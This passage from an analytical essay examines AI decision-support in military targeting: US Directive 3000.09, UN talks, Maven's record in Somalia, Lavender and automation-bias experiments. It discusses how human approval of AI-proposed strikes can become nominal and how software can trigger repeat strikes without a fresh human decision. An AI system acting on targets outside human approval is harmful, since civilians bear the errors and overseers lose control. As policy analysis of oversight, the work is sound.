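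Decision-support software therefore falls largely outside the directive. The directive might cover it if engineers connected it to a weapon so closely that the two worked as one system, for example by having it send strike orders straight to a launcher. Other rules still apply, including the law of war and the Pentagon's general AI principles, but none of them is the human-judgment rule officials cite when they promise that people remain in charge.

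Major Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, identifies this as a regulatory gap. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), he wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a human is in the loop, partly because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is managing its speed. The phrase "in the loop" also sets no minimum quality for human involvement. DiNapoli would make "meaningful human control" the standard for developing and selecting targets as well as engaging them. He thinks current practice already meets that standard, though in a disjointed way, so he considers the change less radical than it sounds.

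The directive also binds only the Defense Department, according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

### The revision due in 2026, and Congress

A new version of Directive 3000.09 is overdue. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update is meant to make the department adopt AI carefully and choose systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This standard is different from requiring human judgment, because software that follows every order exactly would meet it even if its commander knew little about the target.

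The 90 days ran out in September. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua summary of Washington Post reporting, the government had published no new version by late that month. None appears to have come out since, so the 2023 text is the latest public one, but it is a poor guide to what the Pentagon will require next year. The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets and expects AI to play a larger part, according to Life.ru, a Russian outlet relaying a Bloomberg report from June.

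Congress may put some of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association says the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons but adds conditions. It would keep the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and expand on it by requiring covered systems to let human operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

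The record-keeping rule would be most useful for reviewing the judgments made before the strike order, because an investigator could see why the software proposed the truck. But if the final law covers only weapons, the rule might not apply to a program that passes its proposals to an officer, for the same reason that the directive does not.

The committee would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work against adversaries who adapt, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A new repository would collect failures and near misses. The draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. When the committee finished, the bill still had to pass both chambers.

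### "Human judgement and control" at the United Nations

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The treaty's expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on these weapons.

The draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), held that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" is about as vague as the American "appropriate", but the draft went on to list what states should do about it:

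- have a human assess the legal obligations, particularly for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- stop the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
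- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures would turn an open-ended approval into one with stated limits, such as four launchers, one square and six hours. They would not guarantee that a human could abort the attack. Because of the "and/or" in the fourth measure, a weapon with a reliable timer could satisfy it even if no one could recall the weapon.

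In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) welcomed the human-control paragraph of a later draft, particularly its specific measures, as practical guidance for operations. Much of that detail was cut in the final session. The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others had removed or narrowed. The final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also drops ethics, as well as design and development, and narrows the scope from all international law to the law of war.

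IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports another deletion, that of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. According to 谭's account of the same reporting, the changes came on the last day, in a closed meeting where the American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers and small delegations struggled to keep up.

Human Rights Watch, a critic of the changes, says the report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But the wording now puts "control" first and attaches "human" to "judgment". Greece preferred the older order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia's position leaves states the most room to define human control. At a meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations'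 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control important but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. On that view, a government could define a click on a daily list as human control.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from states including the US and Russia kept the convention's review conference in November from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is done.

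Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a pro-treaty account of how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward. It sets a two-year drafting task, which the experts' earlier mandate to "consider and formulate" elements had not clearly done, but it does not yet impose any new duty on anyone who runs a kill chain.

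Even if the December 2025 draft had been binding, it would not have covered most of the software in the middle of the chain. The draft characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The next table applies that wording and the American directive to three ways of striking the launcher. The classifications are interpretations, and a government's lawyers might dispute them, especially the middle row.

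| Arrangement | US Directive 3000.09 | UN draft of December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software finds and ranks the launcher, and an officer orders the strike | Covers the guided weapon but not the software | Not covered |
| Software sends the strike order to a weapon unless an officer objects within a minute | Probably covered, if software and weapon count as one system | Probably covered, because the system can strike without an operator intervening |
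| Drones attack any launcher inside a square for six hours | Covered | Covered, even though a commander set the parameters |

Requiring an officer to click moves the second arrangement into the first row. This gives a military a legal reason to keep a person at the end of the chain, but no comparable reason to keep one in the middle. The word "can" in the draft might limit this effect. If an administrator can switch off the click requirement, the system is still able to strike without an operator, and a strict reader would still call it an autonomous weapon.

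### Supporting the chain and controlling it

American military leaders have repeatedly said that AI will not replace people in making the final decision on strikes. Task & Purpose attributes a version of this position to "commanders", though the officers it quotes have retired. David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI to help select targets because his command collected far more information than its analysts could process.

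Votel's point is strong. If a staff never opens half of its drone video, software that searches it gives people more to judge and could show them a school bus they would otherwise miss. The harder cases are those where the software also decides which parts of the video matter. An agent that resolves a disagreement between two sensors and reports a single identification supports the chain, in that an officer still gives the order, but it also controls what the order is about. Deptula's standard for telling support from control is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which relies on the phrase the directive leaves undefined.

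Some officials were less categorical while in office than the reassurances are. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, with people making the ethical decisions in certain "key areas". DiNapoli also quotes Craig Martell, one of Stanley's predecessors, who in 2024 asked whether every autonomous decision would always have a human in the loop and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore." Neither man proposed letting software start bombing villages, and O'Shaughnessy's command has to deal with incoming missiles. But both treat human approval as something to require selectively, which a promise about "final decision-makers" doesn't convey.

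### What an AI company can forbid

The companies that supply the models have tried to set limits through contracts. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk for keeping such limits, including its ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had never before given an American company that label, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

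The dispute was partly about whether machines may kill without permission, but the two sides also disagreed about who should set the limit, a supplier by contract or the government by law and policy. Both positions have some merit. A company knows the weaknesses of its model better than a buyer does, but an elected government has reason to object if a private firm can decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

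The disputed term, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, was in force during the Iran war while Claude was working inside Maven, in the steps between detection and strike. The term forbade a model to run a weapon with nobody deciding to strike. More tellingly for the kill chain, it allowed the same model to summarise the evidence, rank the targets and draft the options, provided an officer signed at the end. The contract and the UN draft therefore set almost the same limit.

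Other suppliers now have a strong reason not to insist even on that. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, report that the June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. It also places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A company that accepts those conditions relies on government policy to protect the last approval, and the main part of that policy is the directive now under revision.

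### Does protecting the last approval protect judgment?

The first argument for keeping human approval of the strike order is responsibility. The December 2025 draft states that the law of war binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not machines. If an officer gave the order, investigators can question that officer and a court may be able to try them. Knowing this beforehand gives the officer a reason to be careful. Without a named approver, responsibility for harm to the village might be spread over a programmer, a commander who wrote criteria in spring and an agent that nobody can punish.

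A required approval also gives the chain a clear stopping point, where a person can catch anything that has changed since the analysis, such as children crossing the yard. If the network fails, the strike has to wait. A single approval is also much easier to define, inspect and put in a treaty than the dozens of small judgments before it. Negotiators could not agree on the word "negotiate", so they are unlikely to agree soon on how an agent should merge two radar tracks.

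Davidovic's objection to relying on final human decisions is that the officer answers a question someone or something else has already framed. This limits what even a perfect officer can do. Suppose an officer receives 100 proposals, ten of them are wrong, and the files contain a reason for doubt in four of those ten. An officer who never misses anything will stop those four, but the other six will go through with a valid signature. Appointing a more senior officer or requiring two signatures cannot stop any of the six if the new approvers see only the same files. A human analyst at the fix step might catch some of them, and so might a rule that the file must show what the software discarded.

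The officer's responsibility is weaker in those six cases too. It seems unfair to blame someone for believing an identification that gave no cause for doubt, and blame has little deterrent effect if the officer cannot tell which files need more care. The approval may also make everyone else less careful, because an engineer or analyst who knows that an officer will check the target has an excuse to let a doubtful one through.

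On balance, militaries should keep the last approval because it makes someone responsible for the strike and gives them a chance to stop it, and they should not trade it for better records or testing. This argument fails when officials treat the approval as proof that people still judge the target. How much the officer judges depends partly on their time and information, and partly on which answers the procedure accepts. If the officer can send the proposal back and ask about the chance of hitting the truck after it leaves the village, they can change the staff's question instead of only approving or rejecting the bomb.

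## Assess: learning what the strike did

Suppose the officer approves the strike on the suspected launcher in the village, and after the bomb lands, a drone films a burning truck. The staff must find out what the bomb did to the truck and to anyone nearby. They may also learn whether the truck was a launcher at all, which matters for other strikes because the software that picked it out is still picking out others.

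The crew's first look after a strike is part of the assess step. Slower work follows in combat assessment, the last phase of the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide that phase into three parts. Battle damage assessment estimates what the strike did to the target. Munitions effectiveness assessment compares the weapon's performance with the planners' prediction, and can continue for years after a war. The third part is a recommendation to strike again or move on. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches the method in five days.

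### Three stages of damage assessment

| Stage | Question | Who works on it | Report due | What comparing images can settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Physical damage | Did the weapon hit, and what did it break? | The unit that fired, and intelligence units that can see the target | 1 to 2 hours after information arrives | Most of it, if the damage is visible from above |
| 2. Loss of function | Can the target still do its job, and how long would repairs take? | Damage analysts, ideally with the person who developed the target | 4 to 6 hours after information arrives | Part of it, such as whether vehicles still come and go |
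| 3. Target system | What has the enemy's wider system lost? | Specialists at the regional command or at national level | Daily | Very little |

The last column is an interpretation. The other columns follow the Joint Chiefs, who also have a designated cell collate the reports and make the final assessment.

In the village, the first stage might show that the truck has burnt out. The second might show that the launcher cannot fire and that the brigade needs four days to replace it. The third might show that the brigade has five launchers left and can still cover the river. Commanders consider whether the crossing should go ahead in a separate assessment of the campaign, using the third-stage finding as one input.

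Software that compares pictures from before and after a strike suits the first stage best. Even there, "no damage" and "destroyed" are easy to identify, but anything in between takes subjective judgment. An enemy may also hide damage, or exaggerate it to avoid another strike. At the second stage, analysts infer the loss of function from the damage and other intelligence, so they need to know what the target did before the strike. The Joint Chiefs warn that analysts often have little information, and that damage assessment needs more than post-strike imagery.

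When no image of the target is available after a strike, analysts usually leave the assessment blank. If the commander wants an estimate, they can enter the predicted damage as a placeholder and update it as they learn that the aircraft flew and the bomb released. This is sensible as long as everyone remembers that the number came from a weapons model. A predicted 90 percent chance of destroying a launcher, for example, is calculated on the assumption that the launcher exists.

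### A perfect hit on the wrong truck

At this step, someone has to combine the evidence and judge whether the target was what the staff thought it was, and whether they should still trust the method that selected it. The three stages do not clearly assign this judgment to anyone. Second-stage analysts come close, because they are supposed to verify that planners correctly identified the target's critical elements, but that check is mostly about which part of a site mattered. The weapons assessment can recommend a different fuze or tactic, but it has no obvious place for a finding that the target was misidentified, such as that the truck carried pipes.

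The evidence is often available. The earlier launcher example left an 81 percent chance that this was the right truck with its load still aboard. Suppose that a loaded launcher sets off visible secondary explosions 80 percent of the time when a bomb hits it, and that any other truck does so 5 percent of the time. (Both figures are invented.) If the drone films a fire but no secondary explosions, the chance that the truck was a loaded launcher becomes

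(0.81 × 0.2) ÷ (0.81 × 0.2 + 0.19 × 0.95) ≈ 0.47

or slightly less than half. If the drone does film secondary explosions, the chance rises to about 99 percent. The first-stage report could be identical in both cases: one truck, destroyed, confirmed.

Adding up such reports makes the problem worse. The detector in the earlier example raised 585 alarms, of which 90 were for launchers. A force that hit all 585 vehicles would have a perfect record by physical damage, even though 495 of them were ordinary vehicles. If engineers then fed those strikes back into the software as successful examples, they would be training it on 495 false alarms labeled as correct.

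To judge the method, someone has to establish independently what a sample of the struck vehicles really were. Suppose the software is said to be right 95 percent of the time, and investigators check 20 vehicles. If that rate is accurate, they should expect one mistake, and the chance of finding four or more is less than 2 percent. Four mistakes would therefore be a good reason to stop using the software on trucks. The sample has to be random, because investigators who look only at strikes that relatives complained about will overestimate the error rate, and a command that looks only at its own video will probably underestimate it.

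The Joint Chiefs consider ground teams the best way to study weapon effects and want plans for them ready early, because the evidence does not last. A team could also establish what the truck was carrying. In an air campaign with no troops nearby, however, a team may not reach the site until the war is over, if at all.

### When one strike leads to the next

Analysts decide whether to recommend another strike by combining their assessments of the damage and the weapon's performance, then comparing the result with a measure the staff chose beforehand, such as cutting a site's output by at least half. The recommendation can appear in a second- or third-stage report, but a new strike still requires someone with engagement authority to act on it.

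Software can remove that person without anyone deciding to remove them:

1. An image-comparison program scores the damage to the truck at 60 percent.
2. A rule treats any score below 80 percent as a failure and puts the truck back in the queue.
3. A planning program picks another weapon, using the identification, validation and casualty estimate already on file.
4. The second strike goes ahead under the first approval, if that approval covered the target until its destruction or covered any launcher in the area until six o'clock.

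In a sense, someone approved the second strike, but hours earlier and without knowing it would happen. The estimate of two casualties was based on the village being asleep, but neighbours have since come out to fight the fire and carry away the wounded.

People make this mistake without software too. In April 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia hit a vehicle carrying a woman, Luul, and her young daughter Mariam. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* argues that the operators could have paused after the first missile and looked again. Instead, they launched a second, which killed both. A rule that repeated strikes automatically would remove the opportunity to pause.

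The rule also turns assessment errors into new strikes. If the program scores 10 percent of destroyed vehicles as intact, a force that destroys 1,000 vehicles will launch about 100 unnecessary second strikes. But quick assessment can save lives when it leads planners to cancel a second bomb they had already scheduled. Treating every repeat as a new strike, with a fresh look and a new casualty estimate, would keep that benefit. It would take little extra work, since the assessment has already produced recent pictures of the place.

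In Klare's account, Maven reviews damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes, which is most of this loop. Officials say a commander still decides on each strike, so the loop is not fully automated as long as that commander actually examines the new list.

### Somalia before and after Maven

If nobody checks the method strike by strike, outsiders can at least compare civilian harm before and after a military adopts it. Shabibi (2026) tried this for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, working with Airwars, which records civilian harm. Shabibi compares the two years before and the two years after Maven reached American special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017.

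Airwars collects local reports of alleged American strikes, grades the evidence and gives a range of deaths for each strike. The comparison uses the minimum of each range. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives most of the figures in the table. The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those figures by division.

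| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more bombing accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and deadlier strikes for the other 19. It is also less certain that strikes became deadlier, because the counts are small, about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). A gap of this size would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed.

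The War Horse reports that the Obama administration widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, and that President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017. That order lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations in Africa until that June, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically", and that the command then carried out strikes it would previously have rejected. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors.

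The March order came some eight months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. It would be better to compare April to December 2017, when the rules were loose and Maven had not arrived, with the months that followed. Even that would be weak evidence, because information on which strikes used Maven is classified. The study itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample.

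The count itself is uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries' forces operate there, and that observers can attribute another country's strike to the United States. The total also depends on how strong the evidence for an incident must be. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers the whole campaign since 2007, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents with fair reporting or American confirmation, and 244 to 407 if every allegation is included. Applying the same standard to both periods would not by itself create a rise in the count, but better local reporting after 2017 might.

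The study therefore doesn't show that Maven killed more civilians, but it undercuts the claim that early AI targeting made strikes safer, since nothing in the Somali figures supports that claim. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it would be expected to increase the number of strikes, and controlling for that number could hide part of its effect.

The article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told its author that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Hiiraan Online reported that in 2019 US Africa Command said none of its air strikes had injured or killed a civilian, citing post-strike intelligence that outside groups lack. Later that year, the command acknowledged killing the woman and child in the April 2018 strike, which it had first reported as killing five militants and no civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported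 that by February 2020 the command was reviewing allegations from Airwars, including some it had already assessed. Airwars' page lists five deaths that US forces have confirmed.

Classified intelligence could well explain some of the gap. U.S. Africa Command also says that its assessments exclude civilians who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. That follows the law of war, but it makes a method of selecting targets harder to check. If analysts classify the dead using the same intelligence that made them targets, a farmer misidentified as a fighter will still be counted as one.

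Repeating the study for today's Maven would be harder. DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

### A record that reaches back to the failed step

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A strike on a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. That month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that computer vision had helped identify the night's targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake.

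Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the strike, Central Command first said there was no indication that it had. Central Command later said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had described. It also told The Independent that it had found no errors in the vetting or the collateral damage estimate (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026).

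Dorsey, the legal scholar, told The Independent that the reply implies the military keeps no record that would let it trace the intelligence behind a strike. Another agency may hold such a record, or nobody may have searched for it, but in either case an investigator still doesn't have it. Al-Rawi had stepped outside after hearing noise overhead, so the car may have been correctly identified and the failure may have come in the last look before the weapon was released. Nobody can tell from Central Command's statements whether that is what happened. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that the assessors had not examined the technology used to choose the target.

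An assessment can find the failed step only if people and software recorded the right things beforehand:

| Step that failed | How it might fail in the village | What the record must contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find or fix | Software takes a covered truck for a launcher | Model version, its confidence at the time, the date of each observation, the reports it set aside |
| Track | A different truck comes out from behind the hill | Every gap in the track, and why someone or something resumed it |
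| Target | The casualty estimate misses the night shift | Whether each figure came from a table or an observation, and the options rejected |
| Engage | Someone walks into the yard | What the officer and crew had on screen, and when they last looked |
| Assess | Software counts any burnt truck as a launcher | The images, who or what judged them, and separate evidence of what the truck was |

All these systems have to use the same identifier for a target, or an investigator will have five logs and no way to match them. They also have to log each step as it happens, since an agent's later account of its reasons may be wrong. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products, but the notice would help here only if it stayed with the target's file.

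Working backwards from harm to its cause is feasible on a large scale. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) sorted thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen by the mechanism that caused the harm, such as a failure to notice civilians in the area of fire. A command could likewise sort incidents by the step in the kill chain and the software version involved.

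The command would then need to act on the answer before the next strike. If investigators learn that one version of a model misclassifies pipe lorries as launchers, the command should be able to find every current target that depends on that version and hold it until a person has reviewed it again. Official findings now arrive far too late for that. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon's acceptance that it killed those civilians in Yemen in 2025 became public only in August 2026. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, even a one-month investigation would finish after about 10,000 more strikes.

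## How to tell whether an approval is a real decision

Official findings about a wrong strike can take months or years, so a command needs a quicker way to learn whether its approval step is stopping anything. It can check whether the approving officer was able to make a real decision, which a signature alone doesn't show. The officer needs enough time, evidence independent of the recommendation, the competence to judge that evidence, and freedom to refuse without penalty. A refusal must also change the outcome.

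A failure on any one of these can keep an approval from being a real decision. For example, an expert who has an hour but can read only the software's own summary has little to base a judgment on.

| Test | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough time | Review time for each target, split by difficulty | A file can be open while nobody reads it, and an officer who has followed a target for weeks may need only a minute |
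| Independent evidence | How often the officer opened material that the software had not selected | Two reports may go back to the same source |
| Competence | Accuracy on old cases with known answers, with and without the software | Old cases may be easier than current ones |
| Freedom to refuse | Refusal rate, the work a refusal takes, and what later happens to people who refuse | A low refusal rate may mean good recommendations |
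| Effect of a refusal | Share of refused targets that forces strike anyway within a few days | New evidence may have settled the doubt |

### Eighty-six seconds

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and every proposal goes to a single approval seat. Each target then gets about 86 seconds of review. With ten seats, each gets 14.4 minutes. These figures assume that every seat is staffed all day and that proposals arrive evenly. If half of them arrive within four hours, each of those gets 29 seconds with one seat and just under five minutes with ten.

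Whether 86 seconds is enough depends on what the officer has to do. If a proper check means looking at the latest image, reading the dates on the reports and asking an analyst one question, and this takes ten minutes, one seat can check 144 targets a day. The other 856 either wait or go through unchecked. Ten seats can check all 1,000, so the number of seats largely determines whether anybody examines the targets.

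Splitting the files among ten officers makes a recurring fault harder to notice. A fault that affects 30 files reaches each officer only about three times, which is easy to put down to chance, so someone has to compare refusals across all ten officers.

Real campaigns have run at similar rates. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds. They attribute 2,000 of these to Grok, xAI's language model. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take nine posts staffed around the clock, which a large military can certainly provide. For targets already on file, a short final check might have been reasonable if the earlier work was sound and still current.

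The variation in an officer's review times is more useful than the average. An officer who spends 40 seconds on every file, easy or hard, is probably following a routine. One who spends 20 seconds on most files and 15 minutes on a few is probably making decisions, even if the two averages are the same.

### Twenty seconds: the reports about Lavender

The best-known account of approvals that take seconds comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call described Lavender, software the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected militants. Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the reports relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officials, and that the program had identified 37,000 potential targets, according to the Guardian.

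According to the investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just enough to make sure the person was male. They did so even though the army knew the system made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases. Fortune (2024) reports that the army had historically allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative.

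The army rejects this account of the human role, saying that the computer-generated data is only advisory and that people still make the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover notes that the army's statement did not deny that Lavender exists.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also calls the story about approvals in seconds "likely incorrect," citing later Washington Post reporting, and says that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the main human decision was a commander's choice of threshold, made once for thousands of people. That is a real decision about an error rate, but it doesn't show that anybody judged whether a particular man was a fighter.

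If the reported numbers are right, one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the reported 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the names were wrong. Checking that each person was male would catch very few of these errors if most of the people wrongly marked were men, and spending 20 minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would catch no more.

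A fuller check would have been feasible. At 14.4 minutes a name, the whole list would have taken 8,880 hours, which 37 officers could have covered in 30 eight-hour days. They would also have needed information to check the names against.

### What an independent reviewer adds

A second opinion can matter a lot, as with the launcher detector from the find step. Among 10,000 vehicles, including 100 launchers, it raised 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms were right.

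If a reviewer with separate evidence keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and rejects 90 percent of the false ones, 81 real targets and about 50 false ones remain. About 62 percent of the approved targets are then right. This is a large improvement, but more than a third of the approved strikes would still hit the wrong thing, because even a competent reviewer cannot make up for a very weak detector when real targets are rare.

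The improvement follows a simple rule:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of true alarms kept ÷ share of false alarms kept)

Before review, the odds that an alarm is true are 90 to 495, or 2 to 11. This reviewer keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and 10 percent of the false ones, which multiplies the odds by nine, to 18 to 11. An alarm the reviewer keeps therefore has a 62 percent chance of being true.

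A reviewer who sees only the software's summary may add nothing. The summary lists the reasons for the alarm, and these can be the same for a launcher as for a pipe lorry misidentified as a launcher. Suppose the reviewer feels uneasy and refuses one proposal in five. Unable to tell true targets from false ones, the reviewer refuses about a fifth of each, leaving 72 true targets and 396 false ones. True targets still make up 15 percent of the list. The refusal rate would probably impress an auditor, but the 117 refusals have not made the list any more accurate.

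To test whether evidence is independent, a command has to trace where each piece came from. An image from another sensor is usually independent, and so is the opinion of an analyst who looked at the picture before seeing the software's label. A second language model that reads the same reports adds much less, because it can repeat their errors. The number of signatures doesn't establish independence either. In Airwars' fictional case, an analyst runs out of time and confirms the software's score, the software writes the report, and the unit's command quickly signs it off, so both human approvals rest on the same evidence.

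### Refusal rates and planted false targets

In the example with 585 alarms, the good reviewer refuses about 455, or 78 percent. A command that used this detector and saw a refusal rate of 2 percent would know its approvals were failing.

With better software, the same low refusal rate could be a good sign. Suppose 990 of 1,000 proposals are right. An officer who judged every proposal correctly would refuse only ten, but an officer who never read the files might also refuse ten. The refusal rate means little without a separate estimate of how often the proposals are wrong, which could come from ground checks on a random sample of targets.

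More refusals aren't always better. The reviewer who keeps 90 percent of true targets and rejects 90 percent of false ones would refuse 108 of these 1,000 proposals, and 99 of the 108 would be real targets. Some of those refusals would only cause a delay for a second look, but in other cases the launcher would fire first. Refusing correct advice can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues write that when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

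A more direct test is to plant false targets. A trainer puts files with known errors into the queue, with a block that keeps them from reaching a weapon, and counts how many the officers stop. The trainer should also plant real targets that look odd, because an officer who refuses everything would score perfectly on a test with only false ones. The two results supply the two shares in the rule above, so the command can estimate how much its reviewers improve the list.

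Tests with planted errors can make officers seem more careful than they are. Spotting a planted hospital with a red cross on its roof doesn't show that an officer would notice that a photograph is six months old. Officers who know they are being tested will also look harder. In small tests, luck can strongly affect the results. An officer who catches all 20 planted errors might still miss as many as 14 percent of such errors in the long run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

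How often trainers plant errors also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The review found that people made this mistake significantly more often with software that was consistently highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If a trainer plants an error in every tenth file, officers may be more alert than in ordinary work, where perhaps one file in a thousand is wrong. Better software can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch, though it may still leave fewer errors overall.

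### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice in a simple military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the wings and tail, practised five times, and then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, an adviser recommended an identification and the participant could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still going through testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

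Participants switched their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted switching rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

That may be right, but a switch isn't necessarily an error, because some of the advice was correct. The curve is a better measure of how much people relied on the AI than of how often they were wrong to do so.

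On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing between two answers. Many of them therefore had little basis for judging any advice they received. An officer who can't read radar images but approves targets from them is in much the same position.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey:

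| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

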